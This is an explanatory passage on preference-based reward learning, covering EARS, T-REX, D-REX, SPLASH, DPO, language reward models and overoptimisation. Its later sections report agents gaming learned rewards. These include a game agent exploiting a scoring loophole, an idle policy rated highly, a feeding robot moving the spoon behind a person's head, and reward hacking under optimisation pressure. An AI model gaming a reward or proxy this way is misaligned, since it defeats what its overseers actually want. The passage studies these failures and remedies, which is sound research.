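In EARS, two language models first agree on a short list of measurable features and estimate a plausible range for each. One model plays a person with a stake in the outcome, and the other plays a facilitator. For pandemic rules, the features might be the number of critical cases, the strictness of the lockdown and the remaining hospital capacity. EARS then draws random values from these ranges and treats each set of values as an imagined trajectory. A question might compare few critical cases under a strict lockdown with more critical cases under looser rules. The two options differ in at most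 two features, which should make them easier to compare.

EARS asks about the pair of options with the most uncertainty. If the answers might contain mistakes, it measures uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble. If it assumes they contain none, it finds the largest and smallest utility gaps between the two options across all sets of weights that fit the answers so far. When one gap is positive and the other negative, the answers don't yet determine which option is better. Among such pairs, EARS asks first about the one with the widest range between these gaps.

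The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They scored the learned reward function from −1 to 1 by how closely its ranking of real trajectories matched the true reward function's ranking. In one insulin task, a language model answered the questions using a realistic written description of the goals, and EARS scored 0.85. Prompting a language model to write the reward function directly from the same description scored 0.27. EARS did worse than direct prompting in one of the traffic tasks.

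No people answered the questions. The tests in which the true reward function supplied the answers used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of a doctor or an official. Some imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could judge them sensibly.

### Confident and wrong

A posterior measures uncertainty over a chosen set of utility functions, under an assumed likelihood model. If both the set and the likelihood model are wrong, more answers can concentrate the posterior on a false conclusion.

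In the earlier example, every lawn comes with a gate, and crossing both lowers utility by four points. If the algorithm has a feature for each, the posterior is narrow for the total penalty and wide for the lawn's share of it. Suppose instead that the algorithm has no feature for gates, and the person dislikes gates but doesn't mind lawns. After 400 answers to evenly balanced questions, the posterior for the lawn penalty would centre on about four points with a standard deviation of about 0.1, even though the true penalty is zero.

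Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of their bounds depends on whether the features are good, the chain explores the posterior properly, and the rankings are accurate. Some of their bounds ranked worse players above better ones. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a shelter and scored nothing had a lower bound of 39.0, while one who scored 315 points had a bound of 25.9. The hiding player had survived longer, and the learned reward favoured long games. When the researchers cut every game to the same length, the bounds ranked the players correctly. In Beam Rider, an agent trained on the learned reward had a higher bound over its first 2,000 steps than an agent trained on the real game score (38.1 against 19.5), but a lower actual score (649 against 2,135).

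Researchers can hold back some answers and check whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. This can reveal a wrong β or a poor likelihood model. It wouldn't reveal that the model lacks a feature for gates, because every lawn on the routes in the held-back comparisons also has a gate. The robot would need to ask about a gate without a lawn. But without that feature, every candidate utility function predicts a 50% chance for each answer, so the question has zero information gain and the robot never asks it.

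## How well has the method worked in games, robotics and language models?

In games and simulated robot tasks, agents trained on reward functions learned from comparisons have often performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Some have far outscored the demonstrations they learned from. The same methods have failed badly at games that require long-term planning. Success is harder to measure in language models, because nobody has a true reward function for a good answer.

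### Atari games and simulated robots, 2017–2019

The best-known experiments are old, but they are still among the clearest because the researchers knew the true reward, hid it from the agent, and used it only to grade the result.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks. In some runs, a program compared the clips in place of a person, always preferring the one with the higher true reward. With 700 of these comparisons, agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward made learning easier because it was higher for behaviour that usually comes before a reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a walking robot called Ant, where they worked better. The researchers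 had asked people to prefer clips in which Ant was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers generated by a program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong, but never matched it in Breakout and Space Invaders. People gave 5,500 answers per game, and their answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the true reward because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which an agent that moves at random seldom manages to do.

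Giving about 5,000 answers took five hours, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. However, each result with human answers came from a single training run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robotics tasks.

The researchers also taught agents some behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 answers, given in under an hour. Another robot learned from 800 answers to move forward on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned from 1,300 to keep level with other cars. The researchers gave these answers themselves, and the only evidence of success is how the behaviour looks on video.

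### Learning from poor demonstrations

T-REX, a 2019 method by Brown and colleagues, learned each Atari game from 12 ranked recordings of a partly trained agent. In the main experiment, the researchers ranked the recordings by their true scores. In another, Mechanical Turk workers watched the recordings in pairs and picked the better player. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer, dropping pairs with no clear winner.

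| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Human labels that matched the true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

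T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games when given the true ranking, and in five when given human rankings. Label accuracy doesn't explain where it failed. T-REX did well in Beam Rider even though more than a third of the labels were wrong, but did badly in Pong, where 80% were right.

An agent can also score highly with an inaccurate reward function. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, but the agent found it could repeatedly earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the recordings showed.

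T-REX scored nothing in Hero, where the player explores a maze, blows up walls and rescues people. It also did poorly in some games when the researchers gave it recordings of human beginners, ranked by score. In Montezuma's Revenge, another exploration game, the best beginner scored 2,600 and T-REX scored 0. In Ms Pacman, the best beginner scored 1,360 and T-REX scored 551. T-REX did much better than the beginners in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, which need less navigation.

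Combining comparisons with good demonstrations helps with these games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes agents that first imitate an expert and then improve using a learned reward. According to figures that Brown and colleagues collected, this method scored 35,000 in Hero and 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, using 3,400 comparisons for each game. These scores were still far below those of the best expert demonstrations, which were 99,320 and 34,900.

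Results with simulated robots also varied. A one-legged robot that travelled at most 3.7 units in the demonstrations travelled 15.1 after training with T-REX, close to the 15.9 it reached when trained on the true reward. A two-legged robot improved from 12.5 to 46.9, but reached 199 when trained on the true reward. With one set of demonstrations for Ant, the robot trained with T-REX travelled 7.3 units, far less than the 54.6 in the best demonstration.

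### Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX ranks runs automatically by adding noise to an imitation policy and assuming that noisier runs are worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generated 100 such runs for each task and used T-REX to learn a reward function from them. The reward function gives a high reward to features common in the clean runs and rare in the noisy ones, and little weight to features equally common in both.

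D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Breakout, for example, it scored 95 to the demonstration's 59, and in Beam Rider 7,220 to 2,216. In Q\*bert it scored 22,544 to 850, but only because the agent exploited a known loophole in the game. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. The D-REX results and the T-REX Atari results are each the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

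The D-REX paper also proves when a learned reward is sure to lead to a better policy than the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's shortfall, meaning how much less reward they earn than the best possible policy, must be greater than

$$\varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, γ is the discount factor, and ε_Φ measures how far the learned policy's features differ from those of the best policy. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the second term is 2 points. If no step can earn more than 1 point, the most any policy can earn is 100, so the demonstrator would need to fall short by only slightly more than 2 when ε_Φ is tiny. A bad demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one. But nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

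In the nine tasks, more noise made behaviour almost steadily worse, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that this may not hold in more complex tasks. The paper also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training a policy on a fixed reward function, which may be wrong about situations the demonstrations never reached.

### Newer tests in simulators

Recent results with human answers are less impressive than those of 2017. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes reward networks trained on ratings from six or seven people, converted to pairs. For the one-legged robot, with about 5,700 pairs per person, agents trained on the learned rewards scored about 1,000 with either the standard loss or the paper's new one, while agents trained on the true reward scored 2,540. For a simulated robot arm, where scores closer to zero are better, agents scored −31 and −23 with the learned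 rewards and −3.5 with the true reward.

In 2017, 700 answers were nearly enough to match the true reward. One likely reason for the difference is that people answered those questions while the agent was learning, so the questions reflected its current behaviour, whereas the 2026 ratings were a fixed set.

The same paper compares learned rewards with rewards that experts wrote by hand. Eleven people who use reinforcement learning in their work adjusted the eight weights in the reward function for a moon-landing game, trying to match one person's preferences. Five of them saw only the total reward that their weights gave to each clip, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the person's choices, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. Weights learned with the new loss from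 148 of the person's comparisons did about as well. The participants had less information, since they had watched only 15 of those 148 pairs of clips, but they changed their weights more than 40 times on average. Agents trained on the game's own reward function landed on the pad every time.

Comparisons can also teach an agent a style. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers labelled 118 pairs of drives by how aggressive they were. With the new loss, the learned reward for aggressive driving gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and barely penalized collisions. The reward for timid driving gave overtaking no weight and had a collision penalty of 2.4. Agents trained on the first reward overtook more, crashed more and finished in better positions. The labels came from measurements such as the number of collisions, so this test doesn't show whether people would have judged the drives the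 same way.

### Capture-the-flag with robot boats

SPLASH (Crowley and colleagues, 2025) extends D-REX to long games against an opponent. In one such game, two boats on each side try to grab the other team's flag and bring it home without being tagged. The rankings that train the reward function come from noise levels and game scores, without anyone comparing pairs of games.

A person played 50 simulated games, choosing behaviours such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat" for each boat instead of steering it. A policy that imitated these choices won 99 of 100 games against a programmed opponent, while one that imitated the boats' low-level movements in the same games won two. The researchers then replaced between 50% and 100% of the first policy's choices with random ones and recorded 100 games at each of four noise levels.

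SPLASH makes four changes to how D-REX learns from such recordings:

- **Whole games.** SPLASH compares full games instead of short pieces, keeping one moment in every 40.
- **Contradictory pairs.** If the noisier of two games had a better score or result, SPLASH drops the pair. D-REX would train on it with the wrong label.
- **First and last moments.** The end of a won game must have a higher reward than the start of a game, and the end of a lost game must have a lower one.
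- **Smoothing.** A penalty discourages sudden jumps in reward from one sampled moment to the next.

The researchers trained SPLASH and D-REX on games with a lead of at most two captures and tested them on games with larger leads. SPLASH's predictions followed the real scores much more closely than D-REX's. Within a game, SPLASH's reward rose when its own team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's reward fluctuated too much to show who was ahead. Removing the pair selection, the first-and-last comparison or the smoothing made SPLASH's reward noisier.

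This comparison favours SPLASH because the researchers graded both methods by game score, which SPLASH used to select its training pairs but D-REX had no access to. The result is still useful for tasks with a clear score, since there is no reason to ignore the score.

The researchers also tested real boats on the Charles River in Boston, controlled by the policy that imitated the human player. Against the programmed opponent, their team lost one game 2–1, won one 2–1 and drew one 2–2. The current sometimes pushed an attacking boat out of bounds, which forced it to return to base. These games show that the imitation policy works outside the simulator, but they don't test the learned reward function, because no agent in the paper trained on it. Crowley and colleagues nonetheless take the games as a sign that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for real-world tasks.

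### Reward models for language

Developers train language reward models by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to comparisons of written responses instead of trajectories. They call the resulting score a reward, but it plays the role of a utility because it covers a whole response. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fitting a Bradley-Terry model is still the most common way to train reward models.

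Developers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model, removing the part that predicts the next word, and adding a layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and notes that larger reward models generally perform better on new material.

People often disagree about which of a language model's responses is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that two raters agreed about 73% of the time for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their reward models predicted the choices of the raters who supplied the training data 72% of the time, and those of new raters 70%.

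These accuracies are better than they look. If two interchangeable raters agree 73% of the time, even a model that always predicted the more popular answer would match a single rater only 73–84% of the time. The lower figure applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if they split in the same proportion on every pair. But a model can predict raters well and still favour bad answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that raters may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, and an accurate reward model would learn to do the same.

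### What recent benchmarks show

Benchmarks test whether a reward model picks the best of several responses, but developers care more about the results they get when they use it. One use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, often with an algorithm called PPO.

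*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to its performance in best-of-N sampling but not in PPO. A reward model needs high accuracy to work well in PPO, but the result also depends on the details of the training. The paper therefore advises developers using PPO to train their own version of the top-scoring model, following the way it was made, rather than simply download it.

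*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found weaker links between benchmark rankings and results in use for reward models that try to match individual users. It ranked the models on three benchmarks and again by their results in PPO and best-of-N sampling. The rank correlations (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation) were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 for PPO, and 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26 for best-of-N sampling. The paper's own benchmark had the highest correlation both times. But these values seem to come from rankings of only six models, so even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

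Some newer reward models write a critique of a response before judging it, which takes more computation and doesn't always help. *BaseReward* (2025), which presents an ordinary scoring model for text and images, reports beating the previous best accuracy by 11.9% on one benchmark and 14.2% on another, and coming second on a third. The models it beat include R1-Reward, which writes critiques. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that models that judge in words can usually give only yes-or-no answers or coarse ratings, while a numerical score can show small differences.

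### Methods without a separate utility function

Errors in a reward model carry over into the policy that is then trained on it. Several methods instead fit the comparisons with a single model that also determines the policy.

The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced for language models. In ordinary training, developers look for a policy π that earns a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the language model before this stage. The best policy under this trade-off is

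$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}$$

where x is the prompt, y is a response, r(x,y) is its reward, κ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The paper calls κ β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x)$$

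Z(x) is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The probability of each human answer then depends only on the two language models, and developers can adjust π directly to make the answers probable.

For example, suppose the reference model writes response A with probability 1% and response B with probability 2%, and the new model writes them with probabilities 4% and 1%. A has become four times as likely and B half as likely. With κ at 0.5, A's reward is higher than B's by 0.5 × ln 8, or 1.04, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 74%. If people prefer A more often than that, training makes A even more likely.

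Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that dropping the separate reward model and reinforcement learning makes training much simpler and more stable.

Contrastive preference learning does something similar for tasks with many steps. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume that people judge clips by regret, which normally requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward function. They avoid this by using a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. In that version, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it:

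$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where α sets how varied the choices are. The likelihood model can therefore use the policy's own probabilities. If α is 1 and two clips differ only in whether the robot crosses the lawn or takes the pavement, a policy that crosses 88% of the time and takes the pavement 12% of the time predicts that people will prefer the lawn clip in 88% of answers.

In simulated robot-arm tasks, the method performed as well as earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them in five of six tasks. It also removes the unknown constant at each step, because the probabilities of the available actions must add up to 1. Many policies can still fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, including some that favour unseen actions. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization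 From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method and gives the same two reasons for dropping the reward model: people may not judge by total reward, and reinforcement learning is hard to run.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the usual assumption that people judge by total reward. They replace the reward network with the Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action, and which many reinforcement learning algorithms need anyway. The reward for a step is then

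$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

or the value of acting now minus the discounted value of the state that follows. On eight tasks with real human comparisons, the researchers count their method as equal to or better than a reward network on six, treating close scores as equal. Its average score was higher on only two, and over all eight tasks it averaged 79 against 84, mostly because of one bad result. The main advantage was consistency. Scores varied between training runs by 4.8 points on average, compared with 8.2 for the reward network. The method also had about 20% fewer parameters, though training was sometimes unstable.

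### What is lost without a separate estimate

None of these methods removes the utility function completely. Each one leaves something that a developer can convert back into scores, with different limits.

| Method | What fits the comparisons | What a developer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | A reward or utility function | The function itself |
| Direct preference optimisation | The policy | Scores for responses to the same prompt, using both language models |
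| Contrastive preference learning | The policy | Advantages in the training environment |
| Inverse preference learning | The Q-function | Rewards, if the next state can be predicted |

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, DPO's formula can represent every set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. But DPO changes the estimate and the policy together, so a developer can't test the estimate before it starts to affect behaviour. A developer with a separate reward model can first give it pairs of responses that differ only in length or politeness and check which response it scores higher. This testing is useful because optimising a faulty reward model too hard can make the responses worse.

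A separate model is also easier to reuse. Developers can use it to pick the best of several responses, filter training data or train another language model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* says models that score one image at a time have practical advantages, including filtering and setting a minimum score. It also describes their scores as absolute, which is an overstatement because the unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, the reliability of its probabilities and the behaviour it leads to.

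Lacking a separate reward function is the biggest disadvantage for robots when the environment changes. In the earlier example of the new gate, a robot trained with contrastive preference learning would keep crossing the grass until people compared new clips, as it would with a learned advantage function. With a separate reward function for travel time and crossing lawns, it could plan a new route.

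## What happens when an agent optimises a degraded estimate?

A utility function that predicts people's answers well can still lead an agent to do things those people would hate. Their answers test the function on ordinary pairs of options, whereas the agent looks for the option with the highest estimated utility. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its utility is overestimated. The search can also lead the agent into situations that nobody compared, where the estimate may be much less accurate. Overoptimisation means increasing estimated utility so far that true utility levels off or falls.

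### Choosing an option also chooses its error

Suppose the delivery robot can take any of several equally good routes, and the errors in its estimates follow a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the robot takes the route with the highest estimate, which probably has a large positive error. On average, the chosen estimate is too high by about 1.5 with 10 routes, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

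The robot loses nothing here, because every route is equally good. If the routes differ, the one with the highest estimate tends to be better than average, but not by as much as its estimate suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of the estimate is real when utilities and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero:

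$$\text{expected true utility} = \text{estimated utility} \times \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where σ_U is the standard deviation of the true utilities and σ_E that of the errors. If the two are equal, the chosen route out of 100 has an average estimate of 3.5 and an average true utility of 1.8. With 1,000 routes, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Half of the apparent gain is error, but true utility still rises as the robot considers more routes, so errors of this kind can't explain a fall.

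Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too high by the same amount for every option leaves their order unchanged. It also cites an analysis in which true utility can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

For true utility to rise and then fall, the worst errors must be on options that only a wide search will reach. Suppose one route in a thousand crosses a frozen pond. The estimate treats the pond as a perfect shortcut and gives these routes a utility of 10, but their true utility is −5. The estimate is exactly right for all other routes, whose utilities follow a standard normal distribution.

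| Routes considered | Chance that one crosses the pond | Average estimate for the chosen route | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

This estimate orders about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. A test on 1,000 pairs would include only about two with a pond route, and a researcher could easily dismiss the disagreements on those as mistakes by the person answering. But a robot choosing among 1,000 routes will usually pick one that crosses the ice.

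The simplest remedy is to search less. In this example, true utility is highest when the robot considers about 50 routes, but finding that number requires knowing how common and how bad the pond routes are.

Another remedy is to average over the posterior instead of relying on the best-fitting function. This shrinks estimates towards the prior. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the fact that, if the posterior is correct, the expected true utility of any option a policy picks equals its average utility under that posterior. An agent with such a posterior would have accurate expectations on average, however many options it searched. But averaging won't keep the robot off the pond if none of the candidate functions distinguishes ice from pavement.

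### An agent that does nothing

Brown and colleagues' 2020 Atari experiments show what can go wrong with a real posterior. In Beam Rider, agents with higher scores also played longer games, so a reward function that gave a few points for every moment of survival would explain the rankings fairly well. To see whether an agent could exploit this, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that never takes any action. It stays alive until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps.

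The table compares it with the highest-scoring of four partly trained agents in each of three games. For Breakout, the table also includes the agent trained on the most probable weights. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of a policy's utility over the posterior.

| Game | Policy | True score | Average predicted utility | Lower bound | Lower bound after added rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
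| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | Not tested |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | Not tested |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout | Most probable weights | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

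In Beam Rider, the idle policy had a higher average predicted utility than any of the four partly trained agents. Its predicted reward per step was about a twentieth of the best agent's, but its game lasted 34 times as long. The problem was visible in the lower bound on its utility, which was very low because some sampled reward functions gave idle steps a slightly negative reward that added up over 100,000 steps.

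Pessimism, or judging a policy by its lower bound, worked less well in Breakout. The idle policy, which never releases the ball, had a far higher bound than the agent that scored 401, whose play was good but unfamiliar. Choosing by the lower bound would have meant picking the agent that scored 41.

In Seaquest, pessimism failed completely. The idle policy had by far the highest lower bound because nearly all the sampled functions gave idling a positive total. Its average predicted reward per step was about the same as the best agent's, so the posterior hardly distinguished playing from idling. A lower bound can protect against an error only if some of the sampled functions avoid it.

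Adding comparisons of the new behaviour fixed the problem in both games. In Breakout, the researchers added the two ranked games mentioned earlier, one played by the 401-point agent and one idle. In Seaquest, they added a single 3,000-step piece of idle play, ranked last. They didn't repeat the test in Beam Rider. These corrections needed little new data, but the researchers already suspected that idling would be a problem, and ranking an idle game doesn't necessarily help with a different loophole.

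Ensembles and dropout gave different results. The table shows whether each method's lower bound put the idle policy below all four partly trained agents.

| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble of five networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breakout | No | Yes | No |
| Enduro | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seaquest | No | Yes | No |
| Space Invaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ensemble looks best on this test. Its average prediction also put the idle policy last among these five policies in every game, so its success didn't depend on disagreement between the networks. But it had trouble ranking agents that were playing. In Seaquest, it gave a bound of −321 to an agent that scored 321 and −837 to one that scored 884. For language models, Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. According to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but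 do not eliminate reward hacking".

Some theory supports pessimism. According to Aouad and colleagues, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* proves that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward function can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds. The proof requires the comparisons to cover roughly the behaviour of a good policy. The Breakout recordings didn't meet this condition, since they showed nothing like a 401-point game.

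These tests also judged finished policies, and no agent was trained to maximise the lower bound. Such training would favour behaviour whose bound is too high, and in Seaquest an agent could have obtained an overly high bound by doing nothing.

### Causal confusion

In causal confusion, a learned reward function relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch. They took a policy trained on the true reward, added varying amounts of random noise to its actions, and recorded 324 runs for each task. They then ranked every pair of runs by true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task with no human error.

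The reward functions learned from these comparisons did very well on 1,770 new pairs. The policies trained on them did not.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward, so the learning algorithm hadn't simply failed to find a good policy. For feeding, the scores were 277 and 124.

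In the feeding robot example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every recorded run. The learned reward function therefore gave higher scores to lower values of the spoon's position relative to the mouth, when it should have given higher scores to smaller distances. Suppose it subtracts one point for each centimetre the spoon is in front of the mouth. A spoon 10 centimetres in front scores −10 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0, which is the right order. But a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth scores +10, so the robot moves the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

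In the reaching task, faster arm movement was slightly more common in good runs, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved its performance. This didn't help with feeding, where the spoon's position is relevant but the reward function used it incorrectly.

Missing inputs also harmed the estimate of what people want. When the learned reward function had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward function had all the relevant inputs. A robot with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the robot didn't need the missing information to do the task.

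Higher accuracy on held-out pairs did not guarantee a better policy. Some reward functions with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured how far a learned reward function was from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger network was closer than a smaller one on the recorded runs (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the behaviour that appeared during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

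Trying to keep the policy close to behaviour that people have compared can fail. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to tell recorded behaviour from new behaviour and subtracted a penalty for anything that looked new. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The agent seemed to exploit the second network as well, and performance got worse. The method depends on a measure of distance that stays accurate as the policy changes, which a network trained in advance can't guarantee. Language models have an advantage because developers can compute how much a policy has changed by comparing the probabilities that the old and new models give to each response.

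Collecting fresh comparisons didn't help either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and continued training both the reward function and the policy. The reward function still predicted comparisons very well, but the policy performed badly. In Breakout, two rankings were enough, possibly because Bayesian REX sampled its weights again from the start, while Tien and colleagues kept adjusting a network that had already learned the wrong rule. They describe their test as preliminary, so it doesn't rule out other ways of collecting fresh comparisons. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen et al., 2024) reports less confusion on a small benchmark when the model's uncertainty guides the choice of new comparisons.

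People could also say why they prefer one option. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses these reasons to train a reward function on the features people mention and to reduce the influence of unrelated context. Someone who says "the food reached my mouth" gives information that a choice alone doesn't. The method relies on people knowing their reasons and stating them accurately.

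A reward function can also learn goals that don't suit a new task. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider annotators who want different things but share safety rules. In one simulation, most of the answers favoured a robot that stands still, a tenth as many favoured a fast one, and everyone wanted it to stay out of forbidden areas. The learned reward function scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also scored standing still above moving. Adding it to the reward for a running task would make the robot safer but also discourage it from running.

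Choosing how much weight to give the learned reward is difficult, and Lin and Brown found that performance fell sharply when one annotator supplied most of the data. Their alternative learns a set of skills, which are short pieces of behaviour that different annotators prefer, and then trains a second policy to combine them using only the reward for the new task. In simulations, this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour, with task performance comparable to methods that had the true safety signal. It is another way of staying close to known behaviour, and it assumes that the skills are safe both individually and in new combinations.

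### How far can optimisation go?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" utility. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored its responses with the large one.

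To measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old policies. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

in units called nats. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Writing d for the square root of K, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true utility followed

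$$d\,(a - b\,d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and

$$d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and on the method of optimisation. Both curves rise and then fall. With a at 2 and b at 0.5, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats, or the best of about 150 responses. It returns to zero at 16 nats, the best of about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

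Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true utility fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra words stop helping.

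Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true utility as stopping early. At any given divergence, the penalty raised estimated utility but not true utility. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, the penalty works only when developers set it to stop training near the peak of true utility, which they can't find without some way to measure true utility.

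The same pattern appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of true utility and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for length changed how much quality the models gained at a given divergence, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

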